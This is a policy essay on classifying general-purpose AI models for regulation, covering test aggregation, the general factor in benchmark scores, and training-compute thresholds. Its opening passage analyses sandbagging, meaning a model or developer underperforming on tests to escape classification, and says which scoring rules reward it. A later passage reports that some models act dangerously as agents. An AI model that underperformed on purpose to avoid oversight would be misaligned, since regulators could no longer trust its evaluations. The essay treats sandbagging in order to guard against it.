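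The test's vulnerability to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) depends on how it combines results across domains. If a model must pass in all four domains, weak results in one are enough to exempt it, whereas if any two are enough, a model competent in all four would have to underperform in three. The harmonic mean has the same weakness as the strict rule, because one bad domain pulls the score down. Burden and colleagues recommend it to regulators who want to be cautious about classifying models as general-purpose, but it makes sandbagging more rewarding. The arithmetic mean and the two-domain rule are less vulnerable to it, though they cover more models.

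They propose several safeguards for the tests. Testers should use the same settings and tools for every model, with no human help. The test should take place in a controlled environment with restricted access to the questions, and testers should replace questions that may have leaked into training data. Testers should also reword some questions to check whether the results change.

This conflicts with their recommendation that testers publish the evaluation datasets so that others can reproduce the results, because a developer that has the questions can prepare a model for them. Testers could resolve the conflict by publishing the rating rules, the code and sample questions while keeping the actual test questions secret.

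Secrecy does not help if the model has learned to underperform on tests, or if the developer supplies a weaker version for testing. An independent tester should therefore be able to examine the version that customers use and try to bring out its full ability. The ability curves offer another check, because a model that fails easy questions in a domain but answers harder ones correctly should be investigated further. So should a model that performs much worse in the official test than its developer advertises. A regulator could also require a second, independent test of any model that scores slightly below the threshold before exempting it.

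## Whether broad ability and dangerous ability rise together

Burden and colleagues' results are tentative evidence of a general factor in models' abilities. Other researchers have looked for this factor by comparing many models' scores on many tests, and most have found a strong one. Regulators most need to know whether scores on tests of dangerous capabilities also rise with this factor. If they do, regulators can learn a good deal about a model's danger from a single general score, and a separate measure of breadth may add little.

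### Principal component analysis

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, for weights of a fixed overall size. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

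If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the first component is close to a plain average of all the tests and accounts for most of the variation. When *k* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, its share of the variation is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Four unrelated tests (*r* = 0) give a share of 25 percent, and four tests that correlate at 0.6 give 70 percent. Twelve tests with the same correlation give only 63 percent, so a large share is a little less impressive when it comes from a small set of tests.

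PCA produces a first component from any table, even one of random numbers, so researchers check that theirs is larger than random data would give. PCA only summarises the scores, whereas factor analysis, a related method, assumes that a few hidden abilities produce them. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers can test this assumption against the data, which they can't do with PCA.

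### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The paper concluded that ability is "not monolithic", because three factors fitted the data better than one. These were comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word), and together they explained 82 percent of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word. The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted poorly, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same three groups.

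A much larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a single strong factor. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. Across 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66 percent of the variation. In people, the corresponding figures are about 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50 percent. They had expected four distinct abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They warn that the result is probably inflated because their tests were more alike than those in a full human intelligence test. For example, none of them measured spatial ability.

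In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three explained about 97 percent. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent. This is better evidence that abilities rise together than a high correlation between two exams, because agent tasks differ considerably from the simple benchmarks used to make the prediction. But programming ability drove much of the agents' performance, so the smaller components mattered too.

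The number of factors researchers find depends partly on the tests they include and the statistical rule they use to decide how many to keep. For instance, Burnell and colleagues' separate language-modelling factor came mostly from four tests of raw text prediction, which the other two studies left out.

### Do newer models fit the pattern?

The best-known general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They had results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but most models had taken only a few of the tests, so they couldn't simply average the scores. Instead they gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chose the values that best fit the formula

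expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

Ho and colleagues assumed that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Their index works fairly well, explaining 85 percent of the variation in how long a task models can complete, measured on a logarithmic scale by the time the task takes a person. Models do show some specialisation. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General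 Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis and found one large component and a borderline second one that favoured agentic tasks over vision and mathematics.

Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which makes tests look more closely related than they would among models of the same age. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. He also found that the share fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the last group contains only four models, far too few to show that the general factor is weakening.

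A larger replication suggests that it isn't. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 entries with results on all 12 tests, which range from science exams to paid professional work. It counts the same model at different effort settings as separate entries. The first component explained 79 percent of the variation, more than five times as much as random data would give, while the second explained less than random data would give. Adjusting for release date reduced the general factor's share of the tests' shared variation from 75 to 60 percent, though with so few entries the true drop could be zero. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar single factor in 156 models, but its data came from the same leaderboard operator, so it is not fully independent support.

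Zhu also checked how much a single score misses. A simple average of the other tests explained 77 percent of the variation in tests of economically useful work, while a three-factor description explained 81 percent. The improvement is real but small, and it disappeared with some prediction methods, so a general score summarizes a language model's ordinary abilities well.

### A general score for the EU's upper tier

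Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose using the first principal component to decide which models have the high-impact capabilities that define the EU AI Act's upper tier. Their paper, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, is another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre.

As a demonstration, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, GPQA-diamond very hard science questions, MATH level 5 difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval short programming tasks. The first component explained 69 percent of the variation, the second 18 and the third 6. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, a model's score is

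score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The final term sets the average of the 33 models to zero. For GPT-4o, the sum is

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

Hobbhahn and colleagues list 0.99 because they used unrounded weights. The table shows nine of their 33 models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
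|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |
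| Llama-2-7B | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

The regulator would pick a reference model, and the category would include every model that scores at least as high. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an arbitrary example, and nine of the 33 models reach its score. If the reference were o1-preview, only two would. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the weights. The weights are so nearly equal that a simple average of the four results would work almost as well.

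DeepSeek-R1 came 31st only because it kept running out of tokens before answering. In a real assessment, this mistake would have exempted one of the strongest open models of early 2025. The figure for Llama-2-7B is also hard to believe, since it puts a small model from 2023 slightly ahead of o1-preview on difficult mathematics. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, and they filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates. Errors like these also affect the weights and the 69 percent figure. A regulator would have to check for unanswered questions and rerun tests with suspicious results before relying on a score.

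The formula does not measure breadth. A model with perfect results in mathematics and programming could match GPT-4o's overall score while getting only 40 percent on MMLU-Pro and barely beating guesswork on GPQA, at 28 percent. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest testing in stages and dropping any model that scores below, say, 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. That would exclude such a model, but it would also let a developer avoid the category by having its model underperform on one cheap test.

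The highest possible score is 4.90, so the formula stops separating the leading models as they approach full marks. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing the benchmarks and thresholds every six months and adding tests of agents. None of their proposed tests covers biological weapons or cyberattacks. They set out to identify the most advanced models, which may or may not be the dangerous ones.

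### Hazardous knowledge and the general factor

The most direct evidence on this question comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which investigated whether supposed safety tests really measure general ability. The first principal component of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks explained 71 percent of the variation, and the paper used it as a general capability score. It then compared this score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security.

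The models' rankings on the two measures were very similar, with rank correlations of 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (Ren and colleagues print these figures with minus signs because they count hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety.) Training compute predicted the same results about as well. The ordinary benchmarks correlated less strongly with one another, at 0.675 on average, though a component built from twelve tests is less noisy than any single test and so tends to correlate better.

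Even with a rank correlation as high as 0.875, a regulator that covered the top tenth of models by general capability would miss about a third of the top tenth for hazardous biological knowledge, assuming both scores follow a bell curve. Most of the missed models would be just below the capability threshold, so the regulator could catch many of them by lowering it and accepting more false positives.

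The correlation would probably also be weaker among the models regulators care about most. The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and almost any knowledge test will rank models this different in roughly the same order. WMDP also resembles some of the ordinary benchmarks, which include medical exam questions. Answering questions about pathogens is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, and even a model that could provide such guidance might never cause harm.

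### Newer evidence on cyber and biology

Evidence from 2026 on cyber ability is less direct and comes from comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that open models have been an average of four months behind on the general index since January. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the gap on cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests on two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

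If cyber ability followed the general factor exactly, the gaps would be the same. They are close, and the differences could come from the choice of models, dates and tests. If anything, a regulator who judged open models by the general index alone would have slightly overestimated their cyber ability.

For biology and chemistry, *FUSE* (2026) ranks 12 models on their knowledge, their defences and the harm expected from their answers. The three rankings agreed only weakly to moderately, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.56, none of them statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Twelve models are too few for firm conclusions, but the result does not support using knowledge alone as a measure of danger.

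The general factor is an even poorer guide to how models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models act dangerously as agents, in areas including biology and cybersecurity. Safety on this test had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a popular rating of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was among the models most inclined to dangerous behaviour and Claude was much less so. Results from different tests of safe behaviour are also only weakly correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found a median correlation of 0.22 between them and no general safety factor.

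Some apparent links between ability and danger partly result from how safety is scored. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the most capable models often have lower safety scores. But one of its safety scores combines refusals of harmful requests with wrong answers to WMDP's biology questions, so greater knowledge of biology lowers a model's score. A regulator should measure refusals and knowledge separately, because safeguards can change what a model refuses without changing its knowledge.

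### What generality could add to a capability score

Once a regulator knows an ordinary language model's general score, knowing that the model is general may help very little in predicting whether it has dangerous knowledge. Nearly all of these models are general, and they differ mainly in how good they are.

These studies can't show whether generality matters among models that differ more in breadth. A model that designs proteins but can't read a question has no MMLU-Pro result, so the studies leave it out, however dangerous it may be. Generality still has a modest use in identifying the models whose general scores are informative about danger. A low score is some evidence that a broad language model lacks dangerous knowledge, but it is no evidence of this for a specialist biology model.

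The correlation also depends on how developers have trained their models so far. A developer could remove hazardous material from the training data, or add more of it, without much effect on the general score. WMDP was designed partly to measure how well such removal works. The more often developers make such changes, the less reliably a general score will predict any particular danger.

A general score is therefore most useful for deciding which language models to examine first. Evaluators still need to test biology and cyber abilities separately, including in some models with middling general scores, because that is the only way to find models whose abilities in those areas don't match their general scores.

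## How well training compute predicts capability

A regulator can calculate a model's general capability score only after the model exists. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so compute would be a useful early filter if it predicted capability well. Compute predicts capability well across language models that differ enormously in compute, but much less well for individual models near a legal threshold, and new training methods have weakened the relationship since 2024.

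### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error regularly falls as its training compute rises. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reach lower error. Heim also co-wrote this report, which is another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a leading model has usually been trained with far more compute than the leading models of two years earlier.

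Compute also has practical advantages. A cloud provider can tell how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. High thresholds spare small firms, but only temporarily, because computation is getting cheaper. According to Heim and Koessler's figures, the amount a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the price of a given run falls to a tenth in about seven years.

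Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) adds that the alternatives would be harder on start-ups. If regulators dropped the compute filter and relied on tests for dangerous capabilities, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no risk.

The part of Heim and Koessler's argument that has held up least well is their recommendation to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They reasoned that the scaling laws describe this stage and that later fine-tuning used little compute, usually about 1 percent as much as pre-training and at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of, excluding a small robotics model.

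### Hooker's objections

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques such as letting a model reason step by step, most of which add little training compute.

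She also argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws predict average error fairly well, but regulators want to know when a model will be able to help with a weapon. None of the policies that set thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ included a reason for the number. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, contrasts these thresholds with medicine, where good evidence links low birth weight to harm.

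The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it measures size by parameter count, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough data. Hooker also tends to compare newer models with older ones. These comparisons show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but compute could still rank models of the same age reasonably well. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

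Hooker's point about specific abilities has held up better. Erben and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, accept that compute predicts average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability therefore can't infer much about it from compute alone.

### Reasoning training

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described how quickly the link between training compute and capability was weakening. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Developers have since added reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers.

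They compare GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model also made by OpenAI. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond's science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but that share is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the figure or confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. The writers believe the same amount of additional pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering.

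The evidence from DeepSeek is firmer, because the company has published more about its methods. During reasoning training, its model R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, which is more than the largest share Heim and Koessler had found for a language model a year earlier. Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have expected such a shift if they had written their report a year sooner, and recommend counting the compute used in these later stages of training.

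Even a rule that counts the compute used for reasoning training gives every operation equal weight. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses a tenth as much for reasoning training. The total rises to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the EU threshold for the upper tier, but the model may now solve problems that models trained with several times as much compute cannot.

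According to the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace could not last, because reasoning training would have caught up with pre-training within about half a year and then faced the same limits on chips and money. The writers still expected reasoning training to become the larger part of total training compute, and nobody knew whether each operation would keep adding as much capability.

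### Ability added after training

A model can also improve without further training. The same writers point to OpenAI's o3, which did much better when it could use tools, and to Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to files and other software. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If that is right, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like an unimproved model trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

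*Beyond Training* concludes that training compute no longer determines how capable the most advanced models are, because users can get more capability by using more compute on each answer. The paper proposes keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding controls on how people run models, such as having cloud providers keep records of very large users. It examines twenty such controls and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

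### Do cheap models catch up?

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected results for more than 5,000 open models on six tests. The number of parameters a model needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 percent. Like Hooker's evidence, this is about model size rather than compute. Developers may have made up for some of the lost parameters by training on more data, so the compute needed may have fallen by less. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

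How far models trained on small budgets have caught up depends on the scale used to measure capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that on any test with a maximum score, a developer with a fixed budget will eventually almost catch up with one whose spending keeps growing, as long as both benefit from better chips and methods. This happens because both scores approach the maximum. On some scales without a maximum, the gap never closes.

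They calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute under a standard scaling law. Suppose one developer always uses 90 times as much compute as another, and better methods help both equally.

| | Cheap model's error rate | Expensive model's error rate | Gap in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Later | 2% | 1% | 1 point |

The later model, trained with less compute, scores nearly as high on the leaderboard as the model trained with more, but it still makes twice as many mistakes. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, error rates of 2 and 1 percent per step mean that the later model succeeds 13 percent of the time and the other 37 percent.

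The right scale therefore depends on the danger. If a criminal needs only a fixed level of help, such as instructions for making a known poison, models trained with little compute will eventually provide it, and a fixed compute threshold will miss them. If an attacker needs an agent to work for days without a serious mistake, or to outdo defenders who have the best models, extra compute keeps mattering for longer.

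Fogelson and colleagues also note that Ho and colleagues' general capability index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute tracks general ability. But a regulator can learn very little from modest differences in compute, because doubling compute adds only about 30 percent as many points as a tenfold increase, and better data or methods can easily outweigh that.

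### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B

Two well-known open models show how inaccurate a training compute threshold can be as a measure of capability. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives their training compute, and Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated their general capability scores from four tests.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
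| Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| General capability score | 1.83 | 0.52 |
| Compared with GPT-4o's 0.99 | Above | Below |

Llama was trained with more than eleven times as much compute as the other model but scored much lower. If the regulator took GPT-4o as the reference for the upper tier, the compute rule would misclassify both models. If it took the stronger o1-preview instead, neither model would be capable enough for that tier, and the rule would misclassify only Llama.

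DeepSeek-V3 is far ahead on hard science questions and difficult mathematics, which together account for about 85 percent of the difference in the models' scores. The models are nearly level on general knowledge and short programming tasks. DeepSeek-V3's compute is low partly because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' data contain known mistakes, but DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama and GPT-4o is probably real. If every test result had a typical random error of five percentage points, the difference between two models' scores would have a typical error of about 0.37. DeepSeek-V3 leads Llama by 1.30 and GPT-4o by 0.83, both more than twice that. Llama trails GPT-4o by only 0.47, which could be chance. The evidence that the EU threshold missed a highly capable model is therefore stronger than the evidence that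 it covered a weak one.

Compute is an unusually poor predictor of capability for these two models. Ren and colleagues found that compute predicted how 26 chat models ranked on hazardous knowledge about as well as a general capability score did. But a compute threshold has to classify individual models, and it will miss those whose developers get unusual ability from little compute.

### Too many models above the threshold

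When Hooker wrote, no released model met the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and she worried that thresholds set too high would have no practical effect. Thresholds that are too low are now a more pressing problem, because training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more models every year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many more models will exceed training compute thresholds. It projects that the world's total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year and assumes that developers will use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. It then divides that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent went to models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

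| Models covered | April 2025 | End of 2028 (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast doesn't translate directly into legal duties. It includes models that nobody will offer in Europe, and image and video generators whose status is less clear. But the data cover only notable models and leave out modified versions.

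Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that the higher threshold would cover so few models only briefly, because by the end of 2028 it would cover more than twice as many as the 10²⁵ threshold did in April 2025.

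A relative threshold would last longer than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Erben and colleagues suggest this kind of rule as one option. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

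However, a relative threshold makes a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If a rival then trains a model with 3 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 3 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 10²⁶ is no longer covered, even though it is no safer than before. Developers may also keep the size of their largest runs secret. Erben and colleagues propose basing the threshold on the general trend rather than a single run, and reviewing it twice a year. A regulator could also set each year's threshold in advance, so that developers would know before training whether the rule covered them.

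### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Raising the threshold tenfold would remove Llama 3.1-405B from the upper tier, but it would leave DeepSeek-V3 thirty times below the threshold instead of three. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2028. To keep covering every model with that ability, the EU would have to lower its upper-tier threshold to about that level. The two tiers would then nearly merge, because the EU's indicator for general-purpose models is 10²³ FLOP.

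No regulator could examine that many models closely. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in August 2026. That would be one person for every four or five models, even under Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 10²⁵. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms also cross the threshold. Society may adapt to an ability that was once dangerous, for instance by fixing the software flaws that older models can find. These are all reasons to raise the threshold.

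Erben and colleagues point out that whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator wants to achieve. If the aim is to examine each new generation of models first and learn what is coming, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. It should fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model that has reached a certain level of ability.

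The EU's upper tier fits the first aim, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The American state laws fit the second aim better, because they define catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, such as more than 50 deaths. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can give expert help with a biological weapon today, a later model will be able to do so with less training compute. Yet none of the three states automatically lowers its compute threshold.

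A regulator could pursue both aims with two thresholds, a high one for full evaluations and a lower one for a lighter requirement, such as reporting the results of a few standard tests. The regulator's experts could then concentrate on the largest models and on any smaller ones whose test results warrant a closer look.

### What counts as training

Every compute threshold needs rules for what counts toward the total, and each rule gives developers near the threshold a reason to prefer whatever computation it leaves out. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers count, by default, any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state.

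They illustrate the second part with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move during training took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Such a rule can also undercount compute when a language model generates thousands of attempted solutions and then trains on the best.

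Experiments that contribute nothing to the final parameters would not count. If a developer trains several branches from one base model and merges them, the base would count once and each branch would be added to it. For example, a base of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two branches of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. With only one branch, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it.

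Developers often use one model to grade another's answers during reinforcement learning. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers say current rules overlook the compute used to build these graders, though the graders strongly affect what the other model learns. It is at least feasible to count the compute used to run them. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, follows the Commission's hardware method and lists the 32 chips that ran the grading model as a separate item in each stage of reinforcement learning.

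Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data can also push a model over a threshold. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute if other developers could reuse the data, as they could a human-written data set, but they acknowledge that the Act's Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

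There is no satisfactory rule for counting the compute behind a distilled model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. Counting only the student's own training would therefore badly understate what it can do. But adding the teacher's whole training run would put a tiny student of a 10²⁶-operation model in the same class as its teacher, however weak the student is. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute the teacher uses to produce training signals for the student. Testing the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold would be more accurate. New York's original law took a similar approach, covering a distilled model if its abilities were similar to the teacher's.

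To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 percent of training compute. They argue that thresholds are spaced by factors of ten, so an error of this size hardly matters. That is reasonable for estimating total compute, but if the guess about o1 is right, its reasoning training would have been exempt even though it transformed the model. Erben and colleagues recognise this problem and would let the authority demand details of any technique it considers risky. A better rule would require developers to report every technique that greatly improves test results, whatever its share of the compute.

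### Checking the figures

Erben and colleagues want developers to estimate compute from the model's design and from the hardware, and to report both figures. In 23 cases they examined, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A larger gap would be a reason to ask questions. Erben and colleagues would compare the geometric mean of the two figures with the threshold, but this can favour the developer. If the estimates are 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.12 × 10²⁵, the mean is about 9.5 × 10²⁴, which falls below a threshold of 10²⁵ even though one estimate exceeds it. A cautious regulator would use the higher figure unless the developer could explain the difference.

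They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This check would flag efficient models as well as false reports. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would stand out even if DeepSeek had reported its compute honestly. The regulator could therefore use the check to decide which models below the threshold to test.

Finding undeclared training runs is harder. Regulators could require cloud providers to verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, and could keep a register of large computing clusters. Erben and colleagues doubt that the EU AI Act gives the Commission the power to require this, and much of the hardware is outside Europe. *Transformer* considers secret training unlikely because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is a good argument about large companies,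 but it doesn't apply to governments or to models that have become cheap to train.

*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two conditions for training thresholds to work: training advanced models must require large clusters that someone monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better verification helps only with the first condition.

### What compute is good for

Compute is most useful before and during training, when there is no finished model to test. A powerful model could be stolen before anyone has evaluated it, so duties to protect it have to start early. For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommend strong security for the largest training runs. A compute threshold also gives the regulator time to prepare its tests. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator three to four weeks before training starts and again when it ends.

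New abilities will probably continue to appear first in some of the most expensive language models, so high training compute is a good reason to examine a model, but low compute is a much weaker reason to leave one alone. A regulator should therefore be able to extend its rules to a smaller model based on test results, and to exempt a large one from costly duties if thorough testing finds nothing dangerous.

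Training compute predicts capability best among models of the same kind. Hooker notes that models for biology and computer code typically need much less compute than general language models, so the same amount can produce a mediocre chatbot or an exceptionally powerful biology model. Falling below a compute threshold designed for chatbots is therefore no evidence that a biology model is safe. A rough judgement of generality, enough to tell a broad language model from a specialist one, helps a regulator interpret a model's compute figure.

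## Tests for specific dangerous capabilities

Training compute and general scores are indirect evidence of danger. A company or regulator can also test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, or help a person do it, and set duties based on the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a policy of this kind in 2023 or 2024, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it.

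### From a threshold to a safeguard

A company first sets a threshold by describing a capability that would make a model much more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the lower threshold, High, OpenAI must secure it against theft and, in the first two areas, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

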